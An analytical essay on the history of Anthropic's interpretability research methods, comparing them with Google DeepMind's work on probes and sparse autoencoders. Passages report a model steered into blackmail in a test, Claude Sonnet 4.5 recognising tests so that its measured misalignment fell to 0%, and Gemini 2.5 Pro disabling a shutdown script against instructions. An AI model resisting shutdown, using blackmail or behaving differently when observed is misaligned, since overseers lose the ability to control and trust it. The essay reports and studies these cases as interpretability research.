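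Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to match lists of features to messages. It picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the message. But it judged the averaged list to be the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. Averaging loses detail, so it is more useful for deciding which transcripts to read closely than for explaining a particular step.

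Another problem is that features with similar labels can have different effects. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compared two cross-layer transcoder features for "green". Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it. That second feature connected mostly to later features for colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

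They found these connections with the method that the team had used in 2025 to filter out interference, which weights each connection by how often the two features are active together. To see whether the connections help in general, they made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

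| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only ten groups, the exact differences mean little. Still, labelling a feature in the usual way predicted what it does only slightly better than guessing, and Opus was often wrong even with all the information.

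Goel and colleagues also applied the method to the blackmail test, using Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Most of their candidate features related to desperation connected to later features for discussing desperation, but one connected to features for acting on it. Only that one made Haiku resort to blackmail when they amplified it.

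## What carried over between methods, and whether the team was locked in

By mid-2026 hardly any tool from the 2021 framework was still in daily use in its original form, but the team had kept many of the assumptions behind it. A distinction from 2022 helps to explain which ones. Elhage and colleagues listed four properties that a network's representations might have, each stricter than the last:

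- decomposability: the representation consists of features that people can study separately
- linearity: each feature corresponds to a direction
- no superposition: the features do not overlap
- basis alignment: each feature has its own neuron

"Toy Models of Superposition" hypothesizes that decomposability and linearity are widespread in neural network representations, while non-superposition and basis alignment occur only sometimes. Most of what the team later kept relies only on the first two properties. The team gave up treating neurons as units of analysis and redesigning architectures, both of which also depended on basis alignment.

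| Element | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear directions as units | Kept, with a looser definition | Features were directions in the toy models, the autoencoders and the emotion vectors. Crosscoder features can change direction between layers, and since 2024 a feature can be a continuous family of directions. |
| Multiplying out linear paths | Kept | The virtual weights of 2021 returned as connections between transcoder features in 2025, and in the 2026 study of a tiny language model. |
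| Freezing attention patterns | Kept, then supplemented | The 2021 analysis and the March 2025 graphs both take the patterns as given. From July 2025, QK attributions partly explain them. |
| Toy models with known answers | Kept | The team used them for superposition in 2022, and for interference weights and unfaithful transcoders in 2025. |
| Tests by intervention | Kept, and used more | Researchers deleted heads in 2022, clamped features in 2024, patched graphs in 2025 and edited written explanations in 2026. |
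| Sparsity | Altered | In 2022 it was an assumption about features. From 2023 it was also a training penalty, whose form changed by 2025. Natural language autoencoders have no such penalty. |
| Neurons as units | Dropped as the main unit | SoLU was the last major attempt to make them readable. Later papers mostly use neurons as a baseline. |
| Redesigned architectures | Dropped | Models with one-hot activations still had polysemantic neurons, and the team "deprioritized" the approach. |
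| Explaining whole models from weights | Postponed | The 2025 graphs cover one prompt each. In 2026 the team tried again on a one-layer model and was left with about 50 million connections. |

The entry for sparsity matters most for what follows. It is reasonable to think that only a few of a model's concepts are relevant to any one sentence. Most criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns the further assumption that a network trained with a sparsity penalty will find those concepts.

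Outsiders have also revived one of the dropped approaches, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers. In a joint review of attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ask whether training sparse models from the start could make transcoders unnecessary.

### One programme, a series of bets, or an attachment

The same record supports at least three accounts of why the methods changed.

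The team says it had one programme and removed obstacles as it met them. Olah (2023) set this out in *Interpretability Dreams* in May 2023, five months before the team published its first sparse autoencoder paper. He described the research at the time as laying a foundation, and superposition as the obstacle. He hoped solving it would let researchers find larger structures in networks, comparable to organs in anatomy, and features and circuits that recur across models. He also hoped to connect small mechanisms to large-scale behaviour, as the team had tried with induction heads. If nothing else allowed the work to scale to large models, AI might automate it, though he would have preferred another way on aesthetic grounds.

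On this account, changing methods is a sign of progress, because each new method addressed an obstacle that had stopped the last one. The best evidence is that the team often named the obstacle, and sometimes the next method, in advance. Elhage and colleagues described dictionary learning as a possible solution a year before it produced a major result, and much of the work in 2025 addressed hurdles Olah had listed in 2024. In 2026 Lindsey still described the earlier research as a single long-term agenda.

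However, a plan this broad would fit many different histories. Olah called the ideas in the essay extremely speculative and said it was far from clear that any of them would prove possible. The team also moved on before it had removed every obstacle. It never found a way to recover most of the rare features, which is partly why its graphs contain error nodes.

A second account treats the history as a series of bets. In 2022 the team did not know which of its three ways to deal with superposition would work, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that any solution was "on the table". The team put a lot of work into changing the architecture, which did not succeed. Dictionary learning on digit classifiers and the total-information measure were also disappointing. An account in which the team removed obstacles in order leaves out these attempts, or makes them look more like planned steps than they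 were.

The team has reported many of these failures itself, but nobody seems to have publicly described its whole history as a series of bets. That description is partly compatible with the idea of one programme, since people can make several bets in pursuit of one goal. The accounts differ on how much the team learned from the bets that failed. The one-hot experiments taught it something useful about the training loss, but it is harder to see what the digit classifiers contributed.

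On the least flattering account, the team changed its tools but stayed attached to sparse linear features. From 2023 to early 2025, when one kind of sparse dictionary fell short, the team's next major tool was another kind. It moved from autoencoders to crosscoders and then to transcoders. Even the J-space of 2026 consists of activations that combine a few word directions.

Some results along the way gave reason for doubt. For example, the shuffled model scored high, and the classifier did about as well on reconstruction errors as on features.

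The usual measures could also improve without the features becoming any more real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested four recent autoencoder designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so this result doesn't show that Sonnet's dictionaries found only 7% of its features, but evidently their explained variance can't rule that out.

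No named critic appears to have made this charge against Anthropic's team in particular. The closest is a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* criticised the field's deference to Olah and called the disappointing results foreseeable. The comment is about how outsiders treated the approach and offers no evidence about how the team made its decisions.

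### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a good comparison for assessing the attachment account because it had made much the same investment. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and released a large set of them, called GemmaScope, for its open Gemma models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's results from trying sparse autoencoders on a practical task.

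The task was to detect when a user wants something harmful, even if the request is disguised. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes w · x + b from an activation x, with w and b learned from labelled examples. The researchers compared it with sparse probes, which use only k of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, while a probe with a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental ones.

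The harmful requests came from a dataset called HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts also contained jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts were written to look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The test of generalisation used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the generalisation test. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat-trained version of Gemma 2 9B.

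The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, the sparse probe fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that their autoencoders did worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. They trained new autoencoders on chats and fine-tuned the old ones, with similar results. Fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

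Another experiment tested whether the autoencoder had thrown the relevant information away. If x̂ is the reconstruction, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

and a probe that receives only x̂ cannot use the last term. On familiar prompts, training a probe on reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one, which takes it from 0.999 to about 0.95 or 0.96. So the part that the autoencoder left out mattered little until the prompts changed.

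The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early sparse probe relied on a feature for question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe. Anthropic's team had found a similar flaw in its biology data in 2024. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt had sometimes helped Anthropic's classifiers, but Smith and colleagues found little benefit from it, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

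Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. Sparse probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler tools could also find the dataset faults that autoencoders exposed. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly fooled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they had really wanted the autoencoders to win.

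Google DeepMind's team then made improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this. They also cited other groups' failures at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and known faults in the features. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simpler methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, and were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders. But they kept using autoencoders to explore unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made significant progress on its main problems.

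### What critics made of the result

Sam Marks, who had used sparse features to remove unwanted correlations from classifiers, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. In an exchange that he copied below the post, he argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for every concept, might not generalise better than a linear probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the features are. He also objected to counting linear probes as a success for interpretability when nobody uses them to understand anything. He thought the probes' better results should lower people's estimate of the whole field, not only of autoencoders.

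Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if probes work and autoencoders don't, that counts against autoencoders whatever the reason. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but he thought so large a gap suggested that the features had missed the right concepts.

Another commenter pointed out that the probe had learned the dataset's definition of harmful intent, whereas the autoencoder might have found the model's. The two definitions could be very similar and still differ on unusual prompts. The commenter proposed predicting something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

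I think Marks is right that the experiment is weak evidence about whether the features are real, and Nanda is right that it is strong evidence about whether they are useful for this task. Smith and colleagues conceded much of Marks's point in the post, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. For Anthropic's team, the result matters more as a warning about how to measure progress than as a judgment on features.

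Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew that lesson more generally in December 2025. The team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now recommended choosing a concrete task that stands in for a safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only when those fail. It regretted measuring its autoencoder research by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because nobody could say what a somewhat lower error would make possible. Introducing an interview that year, Wiblin said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

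Some readers thought this went too far. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Google DeepMind accepted that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research, and said that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it argued that too many researchers already preferred such work, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

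### Why two teams could choose differently

The two teams were partly asking different questions. Google DeepMind used probes to look for a concept that its researchers had chosen in advance and could illustrate with thousands of examples. Anthropic's graphs are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, no one would have thought to train a probe for the final digits of two numbers and test it on a bibliography. Google DeepMind agrees that sparse features are good for this kind of discovery, and cites as an example Anthropic's finding that Haiku plans its rhymes.

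Someone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders can make a graph with little extra work, and Google DeepMind recommends treating graphs as a standard tool in that case. Someone who would still have to train the transcoders should probably try prompting and probes. Already having the transcoders is a good reason for Anthropic to keep using them, but it can also lock a team in, because every alternative is compared with a tool that is ready to use.

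Google DeepMind also thought that Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic was in a better position than most to explore freely. The group was often among the first to look inside a new Claude model and could read transcripts from its training, so it was likely to find something interesting. Google DeepMind has new models of its own, so this access is more a reason for outsiders to be careful about copying Anthropic than an explanation of the difference between the two companies.

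In practice, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's methods were not very different. Google DeepMind's contributors to the joint review described software from their own work on cross-layer transcoders. In the same review, Nanda and Lindsey jointly listed alternatives to attribution graphs, including reading a model's written reasoning, running many linear probes automatically and simply choosing good prompts.

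Anthropic's researchers also used simpler tools when these worked better. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) used this as an example of the approach he recommended in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, which would make the 8% misleading, though Google DeepMind doubted this.

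The example is evidence against the strong claim that the team was too attached to sparse features to give them up. Such a team probably would not have used a direction from two prompts for an important audit, or published a 2024 study in which raw activations were a strong rival to its features. The concept vectors, the steering experiments and the Jacobian lens all depend on linear directions, and even the edits to written explanations end up as a direction added to an activation. If the team is attached to anything, it is more likely to be linearity than sparsity, and linearity has also held up better in experiments so far.

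### What would separate persistence from lock-in

Researchers choose which case studies to publish, so more successful ones would not settle the question. A better test would start with a sample of behaviours that nobody can explain yet. One group would investigate them with sparse features and attribution graphs. Another group would have the same time and access to the model, but could use only prompts, written reasoning, probes and simple steering. Both groups would have to state their explanations before checking them with new interventions or against the training data.

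If the group with sparse features regularly found true causes that the other group missed, and the difference justified the resources needed to train the dictionaries, the team's persistence would be reasonable even with large reconstruction errors. If not, the result would show only that the tools are weak. It would become evidence of lock-in if the team accepted the result and kept putting most of its effort into new kinds of dictionary.

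The existing comparisons are mixed. The line-breaking study is probably the best case for persistence, since it made little progress until the researchers built an attribution graph. But natural language autoencoders did better than sparse ones in the audit of Haiku 3.5, though the comparison was not quite even. In an earlier audit, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to help find a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

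The simplest tools were enough in one Google DeepMind investigation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown had priority, the model always allowed it. An attribution graph might have led to the same explanation, but with much more work.

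It would also help if the team said in advance what would make it stop. Google DeepMind tries to decide within two weeks whether a line of research is working, and advises others to extend such a period only once if they still have no concrete task to test it on. That limit is harsh for basic research, although it applies to each approach rather than to the whole problem. Anthropic's researchers came close to such a commitment in May 2023, before they looked for superposition in real models, but they do not seem to have published a similar condition for giving up sparse features. The June 2026 scores for autoencoders trained on whole messages compare one sparse autoencoder with another. A comparison with a language model that summarises the same messages would better show whether the team still needs sparse autoencoders.

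## How the team held together

Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson were the core research contributors to the 2021 framework paper. None of them co-wrote the October 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, so the team's best-known change of method came with a large change of people. The table gives a rough idea of how large by counting the authors shared by four main papers, starting with the framework paper.

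| Paper | Authors | Also on 2021 paper | Also on 2023 paper | Also on 2024 paper | On no earlier paper in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021, attention-only models | 25 | – | – | – | – |
| Oct 2023, one-layer transformer | 25 | 6 | – | – | 19 |
| May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 4 | 12 | – | 13 |
| Mar 2025, attribution graphs | 27 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 9 |

Only Chris Olah, Tom Henighan and Tom Conerly are on all four author lists. The lists became more stable over time. Six of the 25 authors from 2021 were still listed almost two years later, while ten of the 25 from October 2023 were still listed after a year and a half.

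Author lists are a poor guide to who was on the team, though. The 2021 paper listed much of the company's staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and people who had trained the models or kept the computing cluster running. Many of them never worked mainly on interpretability, so the low overlap with the 2023 list exaggerates the turnover. The later lists are broad too. The team had 17 members in April 2024, but the paper by Templeton and colleagues a month later listed 26 people. A missing name also doesn't prove that someone left. Andy Jones is on the papers from 2021, 2024 and 2025 but not the one from 2023.

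Core contributors are a better guide to who did the research. The March 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues lists eight. None of them is on the 2021 paper, and only three (Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Nicholas Turner) are on the October 2023 paper.

The turnover continued in 2026. Four of that year's main papers covered emotion concepts, natural language autoencoders, attention heads and the Jacobian lens. Wes Gurnee is the only one of their first authors who is also on a paper in the table, where he first appears in 2025. Some earlier members were still publishing, such as Turner, who co-wrote the May 2026 note on features for "green".

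### Olah and the other leaders

The obvious explanation for the team's survival is the leadership of Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who had led the earlier work on image models. According to the contribution statement for the 2021 paper, he led the project, developed its foundational ideas, discovered induction heads and wrote the first draft. Amodei contributed heavily to the paper's high-level framing, so the research had support at the top of the company from the start.

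By October 2023 Olah had a narrower role. Shan Carter managed the team, and Henighan led the dictionary-learning project, which he had taken over from Tristan Hume. Olah provided "general research guidance", but he was also one of three people who drafted most of the paper. The corresponding author was Olah in 2021, Henighan in 2024 and Batson in 2025.

Newcomers drove much of the change in method. Trenton Bricken built the first sparse autoencoders for the project and argued for using them. Chen ran the experiments that persuaded his colleagues to give up on training models with sparse activations. Neither is listed on the 2021 paper. Olah's long presence may explain why the team kept asking similar questions, but it doesn't fully account for the new answers.

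A co-founder may also have protected the team's slow research from pressure to ship products. But there is no public sign that Anthropic ever considered closing the team, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed protection.

As of early October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced a change in who leads the team. However, responsibility appears to have spread to more people. Olah, Carter, Adam Jermyn, Batson and Henighan signed the team's priorities note in January 2024. Jack Lindsey, who first appears as an author in 2024, wrote the 2026 update that described the move towards safety work with nearer-term results.

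### Hiring people who already worked on the problem

In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the same five people advertised open roles. They estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, so Anthropic's 17 people held about a third of them. The team had hired ten people during 2023. If all ten stayed, at most seven of the 17 joined before that year.

Several people had contact with the team as outsiders before they became authors on its papers. Jermyn commented on the toy models of superposition in 2022, and a year later he was rating features for the team. Hoagy Cunningham led a separate group that published on sparse autoencoders just before Anthropic did. He and Jonathan Marcus commented on a draft of Anthropic's October 2023 paper and co-wrote the next one. Nicholas Sofroniew, who also read that draft as an outsider, was first author of the 2026 study of emotion concepts.

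The later collaborators included Kantamneni, a critic of sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Kantamneni and Engels reported that sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on simpler probes. The following year, Kantamneni was second author of the paper on natural language autoencoders.

The team repeatedly brought in people who had already tried the next method or found fault with the last one. This is a better-documented reason for its changes in method than a general willingness to adapt. The team could bring these people in partly because the field had only about 50 full-time jobs worldwide, so a company that was hiring could work with a large share of the people who knew the subject.

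The team also needed engineers. In a post about the move to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic (2024) discussed the technical problems caused by applying dictionary learning to a model several orders of magnitude larger than the one from October 2023. A researcher who is good at reading attention heads in a two-layer model does not necessarily know how to store and shuffle a production model's activations.

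### Computing power and a tool that suited every method

Other parts of Anthropic did much of this work. For the March 2025 paper, the pretraining and finetuning teams had trained both models under study, and another team supported the cluster. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens. A cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer of the model. Collecting them takes no more computation than collecting one layer's activations, but multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers.

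Few groups outside a large AI company could have applied these methods to a production model. But outsiders had tested sparse autoencoders on much smaller language models before Anthropic published its own, and Google DeepMind's team changed direction even though it also had plenty of computing power. Money explains how Anthropic's team could apply its methods to Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for why the team persisted with them.

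The tools may have made changing methods easier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Garcon*, described the software that gave the team access to its models. Researchers usually study a small model in a notebook, where a few lines of code can read any intermediate value. This stops working when a model is too big for one machine. With Garcon, the researcher instead does the following:

1. She starts a server for the model, which works out for itself how many processors it needs.
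2. She picks a named point in the model, such as the neurons in layer 4, and attaches a short function to it.
3. She runs a text through the model. When the computation reaches that point, the function can save the values there or replace them with others.

The function runs on the server, next to the model. For example, it can find the ten texts that most activate each neuron by keeping a running top ten while millions of texts go through the model. Sending every activation back to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower. The program was only about 1,000 lines long, although it relied on a lot of Anthropic's existing software. By December 2021 the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to study without it.

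Garcon's design does not assume that neurons or attention heads are the right units. Setting a neuron to zero, swapping a layer's activations for an autoencoder's reconstruction and adding a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction all replace the values at one point in a model. A team with such a tool can change its theory of what the values mean and keep most of its software. Anthropic has not published how long the team kept using Garcon, so this argument is strongest for the first few years.

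Garcon's influence is easier to trace outside the company. After Nanda left, he found the available open-source software so frustrating that he wrote his own library, Transformer Lens. He said in its documentation that Garcon's interface had heavily inspired its main features. His frustration suggests one reason to stay, since anyone who left lost access to the tools. But he also wrote that good research in the field does not need large models or much computing power, and his later work supports that.

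### A public purpose

Anthropic has repeatedly presented interpretability as part of its case for safe AI. When it released its circuit-tracing library in 2025, it cited a recent essay by Amodei on the urgency of interpretability research and warned that understanding of AI's inner workings lagged far behind AI's capabilities.

After Amodei's public essay, Anthropic would find it awkward to close the team. But the essay can't explain how the team got through its earlier changes, because the team had already moved from weights to autoencoders and then to attribution graphs by the time it was published. Amodei's part in the 2021 paper is better evidence of early support.

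The team's safety purpose affected which problems it worked on first. Templeton and colleagues recalled that after the one-layer result, a major concern was that the method might not scale to the best models and so might never help with safety in practice, and scaling it up became a major priority. Another group might have spent those months on the unanswered questions about the one-layer model, such as whether its features were real units or useful summaries.

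### Plans, retractions and half-finished ideas

Growth also made it easier to change plans, since the team no longer had to put everyone on one idea. In their January 2024 priorities note, Olah and his colleagues wrote that a larger team and recent results on dictionary learning let them take on a wider range of work, and they set out three areas for the coming months. By April the main groups were working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits.

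Olah and Jermyn also announced a small working group on model architecture that month, reviving a dropped approach with a different aim. They agreed that SoLU had been the wrong way to address superposition, but still thought that other architectural changes might save a lot of effort later. For example, the rescaling before each layer made circuits harder to analyse, and the team had spent years trying to remove it. The group planned to work with the people who train Anthropic's models.

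Both notes appeared in *Circuits Updates*, which also carried minor results the team never expected to turn into papers. This made it easy to publish something and later take it back. For example, in January 2024 Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended a technique for dead features called Ghost Grads, an extra term in the training loss that pushes these features towards whatever the autoencoder still reconstructs badly. Ghost Grads roughly doubled the compute needed, but they argued it was often worth using because more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could die without it.

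By March the team had changed its mind about Ghost Grads. In April, Conerly, Templeton and others published a new training procedure without them and reported that less than 1% of their features died. But in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, published the following month, about 65% of the features were dead. The bulletin makes such reversals easy to follow, while most readers would have seen just the last step if the team had published only finished papers.

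The bulletin also published early ideas long before the team got them to work. In the same January issue, Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah described an early version of the transcoder. They couldn't yet say whether its features were better than an autoencoder's, but they expected it to make circuits much easier to analyse. The team published its main results using a version of this method 14 months later.

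Some notes questioned the team's basic assumptions. Jermyn, Batson and Olah wanted alternatives to their own hypothesis, so they invited outsiders to build a toy model, similar to part of a language model, that demonstrably stores information without superposition. In April, Henighan compared superposition to caloric, the massless fluid that scientists once believed made things hot. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to work out principles of heat engines that physicists still use. Henighan thought superposition might also turn out to be wrong but still lead to useful results.

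He sensibly concluded that researchers should look for experiments that could refute their theories. But the comparison with caloric could also excuse keeping a bad theory for too long, since almost any theory might turn out to be useful later. The bulletin contains many quick reversals on training techniques, but much less evidence of how the team would react if one of its main assumptions failed.

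### Judging progress by looking

The team changed methods often, so it needed a way to tell whether a new one was better. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn (March 2024), argued against relying on a single number. Their example was Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same average, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. In a mature field, they wrote, researchers know what their standard measures mean and usually have only a few theories to choose between. Interpretability researchers don't know whether features are the right thing to study, so they could measure something very precisely and still be measuring the wrong thing.

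Olah and Jermyn proposed looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells are one example. A fault in a microscope might blur an image, but it would not produce rows of little chambers. Olah and Jermyn argued that such an observation counts even if it is cherry-picked, because Hooke's cells were real regardless of how many uninteresting things he also looked at. Their examples from neural networks included the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1.

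One clear case is enough to show that something exists, such as a model's ability to plan a rhyme. Estimating how common something is, such as the share of features that are interpretable, requires looking at the dull cases too.

Olah and Jermyn also pointed out that the structure may come from somewhere else. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, can look detailed just because the image is. The team had run into a similar problem five months earlier, when its shuffled model also produced features that were easy to label.

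The essay's example of a misleading number came from the team's own work. A new sparsity penalty based on the tanh function had looked promising on summary statistics until the researchers read the features. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues used a tanh penalty in their cross-layer transcoders, combined with a different activation function. They chose the combination because it did modestly better on two summary statistics, reconstruction error and the number of active features. The new activation function may have solved the earlier problem. The researchers also relied partly on inspection to set the number of active features, checking which settings gave readable graphs.

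This way of judging progress makes a team harder to discourage than the practical tasks Google DeepMind's team came to prefer, because no single number can show that it should stop. That probably helped Anthropic's researchers keep going through years when their reconstructions were poor, but it would also have kept them going if the approach could never have worked.

### What outsiders can't see

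The public record is unusually full for a company research team, but the company decides what goes into it. Olah has explained that Anthropic weighs each release's expected safety benefit against its risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and that difficult cases go through a formal review. Some of the team's work may therefore be missing because it succeeded well enough to risk speeding up capabilities. Rejected projects are missing too, except those someone chose to write up.

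Disagreements are even harder to find. Chen's experiments "persuaded" his colleagues, so some of them must have been unconvinced at first, but the contribution statement doesn't identify them or describe how long they argued. Contribution statements list what people did for a paper, so they leave out objections and the reasons former members left.

We also cannot know how the team would have done under another leader. Google DeepMind is the nearest comparison, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for it to show how much the leader mattered. Nanda, who worked at both, was a core contributor to Anthropic's framework in 2021 and by 2025 was arguing for Google DeepMind's change of direction. If he had stayed at Anthropic, he might have argued for the same change there, or studying Claude and working with Olah might have led him to different conclusions.
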